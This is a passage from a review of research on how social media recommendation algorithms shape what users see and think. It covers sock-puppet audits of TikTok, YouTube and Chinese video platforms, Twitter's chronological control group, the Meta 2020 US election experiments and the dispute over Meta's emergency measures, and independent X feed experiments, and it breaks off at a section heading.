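A paragraph about someone's age and politics may not be enough for a model to reproduce how that person uses a feed. *PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded two people's use of short-video apps and tested how well a model could predict how long they watched each video. For one of them, who watched a typical video for five seconds, an untrained model was wrong by an average of 7.0 seconds. Adding a detailed persona reduced the error only to 6.7 seconds, while adding the persona and training the model on that person's records reduced it to 5.1. This evidence is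 limited because the study covered only two people and measured watch time on videos rather than reactions to posts on X.

### Other audits of live platforms

Zhao and colleagues then ran their trained agents on three Chinese video platforms. On new Bilibili accounts, the variety of video categories fell by 20% for one persona and 40% for the other after 800 videos. To see whether users could escape a narrow feed, the researchers reversed the agents' habits, so that they watched briefly what they would previously have watched for a long time, and the other way round. They scored the change in the mix of categories from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap):

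| Platform | Persona A | Persona B |
|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Douyin (TikTok's Chinese counterpart) | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The feeds changed after the accounts changed their habits, though some of the old categories remained. The comparison had no accounts that kept their original habits, so some of the change might have happened anyway. Two personas are also too few to rank the platforms reliably.

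In the TikTok audit by Pecher and colleagues, GPT-4.1 only classified the videos, and a fixed rule determined how the account reacted. On 350 hand-labelled videos, GPT-4.1 identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the stance at least 90% of the time. However, those videos came from searches such as "proof earth is flat", so they were probably easier to classify than the average recommended video.

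The researchers also used GPT-4.1's labels as their measurements. If the model failed to recognise a subtle video about vaccines, the account would skip it, TikTok might recommend fewer like it, and the researchers would not count it. Such errors could make a topic seem to disappear from the feed more than it really did, although the test scores suggest that they were uncommon for obvious videos. The same project has also audited YouTube Shorts, according to KInIT's *AI Auditology D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026).

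In *ClipMind*, Gong, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) used AI models that process video to audit TikTok. Recommendations became increasingly similar when a user showed interest in food or beauty care, but the researchers found no rabbit holes of extreme content for war or mental health.

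## Experiments run by the platforms or with them

A platform can give randomly chosen real users a different feed and look up what each of them saw, which an auditor with simulated accounts can't do. Twitter began such an experiment in 2016, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several with university researchers during the 2020 US election.

### Twitter's chronological control group

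When Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts worldwide on the chronological feed as a control group. Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked for Twitter, compared this group with a random 4% of accounts with the algorithmic feed. In mid-2020, the two groups had about 9.3 million daily users, nearly two million of them in the control group.

The researchers found 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in seven countries. They used data from 1 April to 15 August 2020 to calculate each party's amplification among users in its own country, based on how many people saw at least one tweet by its legislators.

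Every major party reached more people through the algorithmic feed. The main party on the right gained significantly more than its left-wing or centre-left counterpart in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Canada, but not in Germany. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the United Kingdom it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Being in government doesn't explain the right's advantage, since the Conservatives were in power in the United Kingdom but in opposition in Canada.

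Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country. The 2025 audit of X in Germany instead found that parties at both ends were over-represented. By then the platform had a new owner and a different recommender system, and the auditors used sock puppets, so both results can be right.

For news, the researchers examined about 100 million tweets that linked to articles from American outlets. The right's advantage was small and depended on whose outlet ratings they used. Outlets with the same rating also differed. Among those AllSides rates as left, Vox gained 16% and BuzzFeed lost 2%. On the right, Fox News gained more than its category as a whole and Breitbart gained less, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule in favour of the right.

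Huszár and colleagues could not say why right-wing parties gained more amplification. They suggested that differences in how parties use Twitter might explain it, and a later simulation provides another possible explanation. Amplification varied widely within each party, from below zero for some politicians to 400% for others.

The algorithm also influenced the control group. Its members saw posts shared by people who had the algorithmic feed, and Twitter still gave them personalised search results, notifications and suggestions of whom to follow. The researchers expected this to make the groups more alike, so the true effects were probably larger than the measured ones. Twitter had also used earlier results from the experiment to improve its ranking, so the feed under test kept changing.

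### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Twitter's experiment measured only what people saw, while the Meta project also measured what they thought. Professors Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led a team of 17 academics who worked with Meta's researchers. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor who was the project's independent observer, told Hendrix in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023) that Meta paid for the research but the academics took no money from the company. Meta could reject a study design on legal, privacy or practical grounds, but it could not block the results.

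For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues recruited roughly 23,400 Facebook users and 21,400 Instagram users through invitations at the top of their feeds. They randomly assigned some participants to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020, while the others kept the algorithmic one. Participants answered surveys before and after the US presidential election.

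The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports how much content changed when participants switched to the chronological feed. The last column of this table inverts each comparison to show the algorithmic feed's amplification. For example, the chronological feed had 68.8% more untrustworthy content, or 1.688 times as much, so the algorithmic feed's amplification was 1/1.688 − 1, or −41%.

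| Content | Average share of feeds | Change on the chronological feed | Amplification by the algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% | −13% |
| Political, Instagram | 5.3% | +4.8% | −5% |
| Untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% | −41% |
| Untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% | −18% |
| Uncivil, Facebook | 3.2% | −43% | +75% |

Facebook's algorithmic feed showed people less political content and much less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed did, but more incivility. On Instagram, uncivil content did not decrease when people switched to the chronological feed. A source counted as untrustworthy if it had at least two reports of misinformation against it, so the content from these sources included many posts that were not false.

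People also spent about a fifth less time each day on a chronological feed than on the algorithmic one. The algorithmic group spent 73% more time than the average monthly user, and the chronological group spent 37% more. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) mistakenly gives the drop as 73%, which is the difference between the algorithmic group and the average monthly user. People in the chronological group spent some of the time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

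After up to three months, the changes to participants' feeds had produced no significant differences between the groups in positions on issues, dislike of the other party, political knowledge or political participation. Stroud and Tucker said they didn't know why. Three months may be too short, and people also get political information elsewhere. The participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, which affected what those friends shared, and switching off an algorithmic feed may not undo its earlier effects.

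### Reshares, like-minded sources and segregated news

In one of two other experiments run over the same three months, researchers removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This cut the political news they saw by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants knew less about the news, because reshares had also brought them reliable reporting, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

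The other experiment examined echo chambers. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found that the median American user got 50.4% of their feed from friends, pages and groups on their own political side, and 14.7% from the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters from their own side. The researchers then demoted all content from like-minded sources, including non-political posts, for some of the 23,377 participants. Like-minded content fell to 36.2% of these participants' feeds, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Most of what replaced it came from politically mixed sources rather than the other side.

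Eight measures of attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims, showed no effect. With so many participants, the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, though a smaller effect could still exist. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

Another study tracked political news links across 208 million users without changing anyone's feed. For each link, the researchers compared the people who could have seen it, those who did, and those who clicked or reacted. According to Iyer, liberals and conservatives overlapped less at each step, which suggests that both the algorithm and people's own choices increased the separation. The separation was greater for links from pages and groups than for links from friends. Of the political news links that fact-checkers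 had rated false and users had posted at least 100 times, 97% had more conservative than liberal viewers.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Around the election on 3 November 2020, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. These "break-glass" measures began almost halfway through the experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the measures had altered the comparison, because they reduced misinformation in the control group's feed for much of the study. Guess and colleagues had not reported this.

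Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect using another Meta dataset, which records how often people viewed links on Facebook. They classified news outlets using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. After the election, the untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24%, and it stayed lower until March 2021, when Meta withdrew the measures. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the measures could account for a considerable part of the 41% difference between the feeds.

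They acknowledged that their definition of untrustworthy content differed from the experiment's and that the two periods only partly overlapped. A surge of election rumours may also have hidden part of the measures' effect. Because the comparison is before-and-after, the end of the campaign could have changed what people shared at the same time.

In the experiment, Facebook's algorithmic feed had about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the measures removed 24% of such posts from the algorithmic feed throughout the study and none from the chronological one, a rough calculation gives about 78 posts in the algorithmic feed without them (59/0.76), still 22% fewer than in the chronological feed. The measures were in force for only about 51 of the 91 days, so the difference would be larger than this. It would disappear only if the measures had been far more effective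 than Bagchi and colleagues estimated.

The original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that readers should not extend the results to other periods. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that they stood by their conclusions and noted they had already warned in the paper that a different ranking system might give different results.

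It is unclear how much the academics knew about the changes. Meta said it had been open with them. Wagner said the company had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. The London School of Economics describes the authors as unaware of the changes.

*Science*, which had published the study, printed the criticism with an editorial by its editors, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, editor-in-chief Holden Thorp said that the paper did not need a correction but that people who cited it before the 2024 election needed to know about the concerns.

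The emergency measures give little reason to doubt that people spend less time on a chronological feed. Without the measures, Facebook's algorithm would probably still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but 41% is not a reliable estimate of its normal effect. The findings on attitudes hold for the feeds people had at the time, but they don't show that Facebook's ordinary feed was harmless, since the measures may have removed the posts most likely to affect people.

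Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, went further, saying the studies added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone caused harmful polarization. Wagner and *Science* both thought this went beyond the evidence. All these experiments measured changes in individuals over a few months. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues, as Narayanan does, that such trials are poorly suited to detecting effects on a whole society.

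### New results from 2026

The partnership is still publishing, but on data from 2020. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment that tested misinformation more directly than those that reordered the whole feed. The researchers showed participants about 70% less content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation and found no measurable effects on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had seen a lot of this content before.

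Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher, reports in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. But nearly 80% of the Facebook content from these sources went to 23% of users. The median doesn't reflect this minority's exposure, and neither would a sock-puppet audit that used only typical accounts.

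The experiment had nearly 16,000 participants and removed about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user viewed each day. Rizoiu calls it good science but says the dose was modest and the emergency measures had already cleaned up the platform. The experiment counted sources as trustworthy unless fact-checkers had caught them at least twice, so the true exposure to misinformation was probably higher than measured. The lack of effects is useful evidence against the idea that removing repeat offenders would quickly correct people's beliefs. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of years of exposure, or of false claims from sources that nobody had flagged.

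Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for advertising in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. They removed political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks before the election and detected no effect on knowledge, polarization or turnout among 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Most presidential ads had targeted the party's own supporters, who least needed persuading.

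*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a fall in the visibility of news to algorithm changes made after 2020, so the harms and protections measured that year may no longer exist in the same form.

### The benefits and costs of company access

With company access, researchers can randomly assign thousands of real people to different feeds and survey them afterwards, which simulated accounts cannot replace. They can also use records of what appeared on people's screens. Ye and colleagues had to guess how much attention a tweet received from its position in the feed, while Twitter knew whether it had been visible for half a second. With data on every user, researchers can also find small groups with very high exposure, which a sample of a few hundred people could easily miss.

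When outside researchers work with a platform, the company decides what they may test. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta promised the outside researchers "full operational and intellectual independence". Wagner, who observed the project for more than 500 hours, called it "independence by permission". He judged the work rigorous and trustworthy, but not a model for future collaborations. Meta let the researchers switch off existing features but not invent new ones that might reduce polarization. They could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it, but they never had the raw data on individual users.

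The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what was possible. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was using network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and they had told Wagner that these were the least likely to find large effects. The order had a good scientific reason too, because the experiments were easier to analyse. But the first headlines were mostly about Facebook not changing people's minds, and the broader description of what circulated on the platform came later.

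Outsiders can rarely repeat such work. Guess and colleagues registered their plans in advance, but Meta had no duty to register changes to its algorithm, and the exact timing of most of the 63 measures is still not public. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its feed when it knows researchers are studying it, though they have no evidence that Meta did so for that reason. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that even excellent one-off experiments quickly become less useful because platforms change so fast. Even Meta could no longer repeat the test of untrustworthy sources in the same way in the United States, because it identified those sources through its third-party fact-checking programme, which it ended there in April 2025.

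## What real users' feeds and browsing records show

Researchers without access to a platform's data can ask users for permission to record what they see. A real person's feed reflects years of follows, likes and scrolling, which simulated accounts lack, but only some people agree to share their feeds.

### How researchers record real use

Volunteers can install a browser extension, a small program that runs inside a web browser and can save the posts or recommendations that load on the screen. In paired capture, researchers collect a user's algorithmic and chronological feeds at the same moment to compare them. People can also donate their histories by downloading the records a platform holds about them and passing on the file, which European privacy law has made easier. Market research companies run panels of people who let the company log the web addresses they visit.

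| Method | What it shows | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Posts and recommendations on the screen | Phone use |
| Paired capture | How one user's two feeds differ | Phone use, and changes over time |
| Donated history | What a person watched, liked or followed | What the platform offered and the person ignored |
| Browsing panel | Pages visited on the platform and elsewhere, often for years | Recommendations, and phone use if the panel covers only computers |

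The people who take part are also unusual. For *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi recruited French volunteers through newspapers, radio and advertisements on Twitter. They offered each volunteer a report on the political diversity of their feed, which probably attracted people who already cared about the subject. Milli and colleagues recruited through a website where people do small online tasks, and 53% of their participants were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey. Researchers can give more weight to the answers of under-represented groups, but that does not correct for differences between people who accept monitoring and those who refuse it.

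### Anger and stated preferences on Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* used a Chrome extension to copy the top of each participant's algorithmic feed. The extension covered the page while copying so that participants wouldn't read the tweets in advance. Participants then rated about 20 tweets from the two feeds. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets. If the tweet was political, they also said whether its author was hostile to the opposing side and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

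The table shows how the algorithmic feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. All the differences were statistically significant.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility to the opposing side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | | −0.17 |
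| Reader's view of their own side | | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The differences look more modest in percentages. In the algorithmic feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the opposing side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. These are relative increases of about 19% and 21%. The algorithmic feed was not a filter bubble, since tweets from the other side made up 16% of its political tweets, up from 11% in the chronological feed, while the share from the reader's own side rose only from 48% to 50%.

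Twitter had found in its own tests that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. But Milli and colleagues found that people valued the tweets in that feed only slightly more overall than those in the chronological feed, and valued its political tweets less. Time spent was therefore a poor measure of whether people wanted the political tweets they saw.

The researchers then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It had fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make a feed more one-sided as well as calmer.

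This trade-off may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, readers saw much less hostility and no more tweets from their own side. The researchers also had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's engagement-based system, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side. Asking about one tweet at a time may miss part of what people want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults considered the balance of views across the whole feed when they described an ideal feed.

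The survey made people consider every tweet, including ones they would normally scroll past, and asked for their reactions immediately. To find out whether such reactions last, researchers have to change people's feeds for longer. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this for seven weeks in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

### What French volunteers saw

Bouchaud and colleagues used a different baseline. Their extension recorded the tweets that 463 volunteers saw on their computers in early 2023, and the researchers compared these with everything the followed accounts had published. If followed accounts on the left wrote 20% of the published tweets but 30% of those the volunteers saw, their amplification would be 50%.

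Toxic tweets made up about 2.2% of what the followed accounts published, and their share of the feed was 48.7% higher (95% confidence interval 37.6% to 60.8%), or about 1.1 percentage points. Morosini and colleagues later found an amplification of 39.2% with simulated American accounts and a chronological baseline. The users, countries and baselines all differed, so a flaw in one method is unlikely to have produced both results.

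The political results were less uniform. For left and centre-left volunteers, Twitter amplified followed accounts with similar politics by 21.1% and reduced the visibility of right-leaning ones by 31.4%. For centre-right volunteers, it reduced the visibility of followed accounts with similar politics by 23.8% and amplified those further to the right by 88%. But only 33 volunteers were centre-right, and the confidence interval for the 88% figure ran from 31.3% to 168%. There were too few far-right volunteers to analyse.

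Far-right tweets were also more common among out-of-network posts than among tweets from accounts people followed. They were 4.2 times as common for far-left volunteers and 1.9 times for the centre-right group. These ratios could reflect a political skew, but people on the far left follow few far-right accounts, so even a random selection of tweets from the whole platform might produce a large ratio for them.

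Twitter also nearly doubled the visibility of followed accounts with fewer than 576 followers, while accounts with more than 110,000 lost 9.8% of theirs. Attention still became more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.72 for tweets published by followed accounts and 0.83 for those that appeared on screen. Both can be true if Twitter repeatedly showed each user the same few small accounts. Twitter roughly doubled the visibility of accounts in the user's own community, a cluster of people who tend to follow one another.

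For these figures, the researchers collected tweets only from accounts that at least two volunteers followed. Those accounts made up about 62% of an average volunteer's list but supplied 90% of the tweets from followed accounts that appeared on screen.

### Which accounts gained visibility

Efstratiou and colleagues used Milli and colleagues' data to count how many people saw each account in each feed. Among 376 participants, half from each political side, 94 saw Elon Musk in the chronological feed and 179 saw him in the algorithmic one. Right-wing commentators such as Jack Posobiec also gained viewers. The Associated Press and the satirical site The Onion lost the most viewers.

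The researchers then ran a regression on 2,667 accounts to find traits associated with gaining viewers. A reply or retweet from Musk was associated with about 1.5 extra viewers out of 376, or four per 1,000. Accounts that posted more agitating tweets also gained viewers, while accounts that posted more links lost them. Both traits associated with gains were more common among right-leaning accounts. On average, 30% of their tweets were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts. Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected if politics had made no difference, and 28 left-leaning accounts, about half as many as expected.

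Efstratiou and colleagues found that these and other traits accounted for the right's advantage over neutral accounts, but not for all of the left's disadvantage. Their statistical model explained only about 26% of the variation between accounts. They used a language model to identify agitating tweets, and when one researcher checked 200 tweets, its F1 score was 0.7. Errors at that rate could hide part of the effect of agitating posts, or make some of it look like an effect of politics.

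### Replies and personal values on X

Epstein and colleagues used a browser extension to collect both feeds from 715 American X users in September and October 2024. They chose users to match the population in ethnicity, gender and party. They surveyed the users on 19 values, such as tolerance and humility, and scored posts for the same values.

People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, so their choice of accounts does not explain why X promoted posts that conflicted with those values. According to Stanford University's summary, people engage more with content they disagree with. In an article for The Conversation, reprinted by Stuff, three of the researchers describe a narrower pattern, in which people mostly liked posts that fitted their values and the conflict appeared in their replies.

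Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media, but they appeared to influence X's recommendations more than likes did. With X's 2023 weights of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, replies would make up about two thirds of the weighted total even if the other 93.2% were all likes. This is only an illustration, because X applied those weights to predicted reactions, and the weights may have changed by late 2024.

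The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, though that ratio doesn't show how large either mismatch was. The three researchers say the difference arose because Democrats' replies were more often objections, so X learned to show them more posts they objected to. Epstein also told 404 Media that X might simply have more right-wing content.

The values X promoted fit this second explanation too. It favoured posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe over posts about caring for people and protecting nature. If Republicans care more about tradition, rules and safety, the same posts would suit them better even if X had learned nothing from anyone's replies. The study was observational, so it can't show how much each explanation contributed. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, says the company changed how it treats replies in July 2026.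 If so, any effect of replies may be smaller now.

In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose which values their feed should favour. The order of posts in the resulting feeds did not correlate with the order in their engagement-based feeds on X, so X's ranking did not closely match what they would have chosen.

### How people reached extreme videos on YouTube

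Early researchers often blamed YouTube's recommender system for leading people to extremism. A *Systematic review* of work on YouTube and problematic content found that six of seven studies of paths to extremist videos implicated the system. In 2019 YouTube changed the recommender system to recommend less "borderline" content, and that change alone may explain differences between earlier and later findings.

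In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) analysed desktop browsing records that the market research company Nielsen collected from 309,813 Americans between January 2016 and December 2019. Far-right channels accounted for 0.17% of viewing time on YouTube in 2016 and 0.30% in 2019. Though the share was small, the researchers estimated that about 335,000 Americans watched such a channel in an average month.

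The researchers found no trend towards more extreme videos within a single sitting. Such a trend would be expected if recommendations were drawing people towards extremes. People who watched far-right videos also visited far-right websites, and many reached the videos by routes other than YouTube's recommendations. This suggests that most were looking for such material. But the records contained only what people watched, so YouTube could have been recommending more extreme videos that most people ignored.

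Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, used a browser extension to record the browsing of 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020. Whenever a participant watched a YouTube video, the extension saved the page, including the recommendations beside the video. The wording of the subscribe button showed whether the participant already subscribed to the channel.

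The researchers used experts' lists of 290 extremist channels, including that of former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke, and 322 "alternative" channels, which they describe as giving legitimacy to discredited views. The alternative list is broad, and Joe Rogan's show accounted for 21.8% of the time participants spent watching channels on it. A small group who had expressed high racial and gender resentment in surveys did most of the viewing on both kinds of channel. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. Only 3% of participants who subscribed to none of these channels watched a video from one of them after a recommendation.

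Chen and colleagues regard that 3% as a lower limit. Recommendations could still have mattered for everyone else, because subscribing to a channel makes YouTube recommend it more. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* notes that recommendations may have first introduced people to these channels. Someone who subscribed in 2018 after a recommendation would have counted in 2020 as a subscriber who had chosen the channel.

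### Counterfactual bots

Browsing records show what people watched, but not what they would have watched if they had let YouTube's recommender choose. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combines real users' histories with simulated accounts to estimate the latter.

They took 125 viewing histories from a newer Nielsen panel, which had logged desktop browsing from October 2021 to December 2022. Each history consisted of 120 videos that one person had watched in a row. In 32 of the histories the news viewing was almost all centrist, and the other 93 included a lot of far-right content. Histories with that much far-right content make up about 1% of the total, so a random sample of 125 would have contained only one or two.

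For each history, four signed-in YouTube accounts watched the first 60 videos in the same order. They watched each video for half as long as the real person had, up to ten minutes, and paused between videos. YouTube then had the same information about all four accounts.

The four accounts then chose videos in different ways. The first continued with the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The second always clicked on the top recommendation in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the first 30 sidebar recommendations, and the fourth picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage. The researchers repeated this up to three times for each history, since YouTube's recommendations vary even when accounts behave identically.

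Finally, they scored every video by the politics of its channel, with positive scores for the right, and calculated:

preference = average score of the real person's videos − average score of the recommended videos

On this scale the average is zero, the standard deviation is 0.08, and anything above 0.16 counts as far-right. Suppose a person's next 60 videos average 0.20, while the account that follows the top recommendation averages 0.12. The preference is the difference, 0.08, which means the person chose videos further to the right than those YouTube recommended. If the second account averaged 0.25, the preference would be −0.05, meaning the recommendations were more extreme than the person's choices.

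The gap was positive for all three ways of following recommendations. In a regression that controlled for the mix of videos in each history, the baseline gap was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar recommendation and 0.016 for random sidebar choices. The gap was largest for people who watched the most far-right content and small for centrists. A test with far-left histories gave similar results.

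In a second experiment, accounts watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. Sidebar recommendations became as moderate as a centrist's after about 30 videos, however long the earlier history was. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after a long history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. The sidebar therefore depends heavily on what a person is watching now. This supports Tomlein and colleagues' audit, where context seemed to explain much of the fall in misinformation after accounts switched to debunking videos.

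Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommendations, if anything, have a moderating effect. That conclusion is reasonable for accounts that follow simple rules, but real people choose among recommendations. If a sidebar contains 19 moderate videos and one extreme one, a random click will usually land on a moderate video, but a person who wants the extreme one can pick it every time. The behavior the researchers attribute to preference may also reflect YouTube's past influence, since YouTube had probably recommended some of the videos in the real histories.

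The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and used only histories from desktop computers. They ran in early 2023, so the results apply to the system after the 2019 changes.

### Why the YouTube studies seem to disagree

Haroon and colleagues found that 36.1% of their sock puppet accounts encountered a problematic channel, while Chen and colleagues found that only 3% of non-subscribers watched an alternative or extremist channel through a recommendation. Some of this gap comes from Haroon and colleagues' broader list of channels and the long chains of recommendations their accounts followed.

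The larger difference is that sock puppets show what the system would do for people who behave like them, while browsing records also reflect how many people behave that way. If 5% of viewers clicked on 20 recommendations in a row, and 36% of those viewers encountered such a channel, about 1.8% of all viewers would encounter one this way. A sock puppet study that found 36% and a browsing study that found 1.8% could therefore both be right.

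Sock-puppet audits and counterfactual bots also compare recommendations with different things. In the example above, the real viewer's choices averaged 0.20 and the recommendations averaged 0.12. It would be correct to conclude from a sock-puppet audit that YouTube recommends right-wing videos to right-wing viewers, and from counterfactual bots that the recommendations are less right-wing than what this viewer would have watched anyway.

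Findings on whether recommendations become steadily more extreme differ less than the headline figures suggest. Haroon and colleagues found that the average score of their very-left accounts' videos moved only from −0.75 to −0.79 along the recommendation trail, and the shift on the right was smaller. Neither design supports the idea that YouTube was leading typical viewers to increasingly extreme videos in the years after 2019.

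Rare cases can still matter on a platform this large. If 3% of 100 million viewers reached such a channel through a recommendation, that would be three million people. Chen and colleagues also point out that the people most open to extremism may have been radicalised before YouTube changed its system. In records that begin in 2020, they would appear as subscribers who deliberately sought out these channels.

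## Independent experiments on what feeds do to users' opinions

Three teams have randomly assigned X users to different feeds, without the company's help, and surveyed them afterwards to see whether their opinions had changed. One found that the algorithmic feed moved some users' opinions to the right. The other two found that changing which posts people saw slightly changed how they felt about the opposing party.

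### Seven weeks on one feed

In July 2023, Gauthier and colleagues recruited American X users through the polling company YouGov. X let users choose between the two feeds, so the researchers only had to pay people to stay on the one they were assigned. The 4,965 people who completed the final survey, on average seven weeks later, had all said they used X at least several times a month.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The random assignment therefore produced two experiments. The first covered the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed and compared those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed. The second covered the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed and compared those who switched it off with those who kept it. The Meta experiment had tested only switching the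 algorithmic feed off.

Several hundred participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, which a language model then labelled:

| Posts | Share of chronological feed | Algorithmic lift | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | +2.9 points | +19.9% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | +1.0 points | +3.1% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | +5.9 points | +27.4% |
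| From news organisations | 26.7% | −15.5 points | −58.1% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | +9.1 points | +21.5% |

The algorithmic feed was more conservative than the chronological feed, but it still had almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, which is unsurprising in a sample with 46% Democrats and 21% Republicans. The amplification of conservative posts is close to the 23.3% that Morosini and colleagues measured with simulated accounts a year later.

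The largest change was news organisations' loss of 15.5 points. Entertainment accounts gained 9.1 points and activists gained 5.9. These figures partly support the researcher Celia Díaz Catalán, who says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that more radical voices fill the gap left by traditional media.

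### The effects of switching the algorithm on and off

This table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and those who stayed. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals for switching on. None of the differences for switching off was statistically significant.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
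| Calls the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

The Republican issues included inflation, immigration and crime. Because some of the intervals come close to zero and these results are selected from a longer survey, the best evidence is an index that combines all the questions on policy and current events. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment was only just precise enough to rule out an effect of that size on its own measures.

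Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are too rigid to change in a few weeks, while views about a current investigation or a foreign leader are less fixed.

The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. Democrats' opinions hardly moved, even though the conservative share of the political content they saw rose more. It went from 5.4% to 9.3%, compared with 52.4% to 54.2% for everyone else. People who were already open to conservative arguments may have needed little extra exposure.

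Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. If switching it on and off had equal and opposite effects, switching it off would have moved the index about 0.12 standard deviations in a liberal direction. The estimate was 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction. A lack of data doesn't explain this, because the sample was three times as large as the one for switching the algorithm on.

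### Why switching off may not undo the effect

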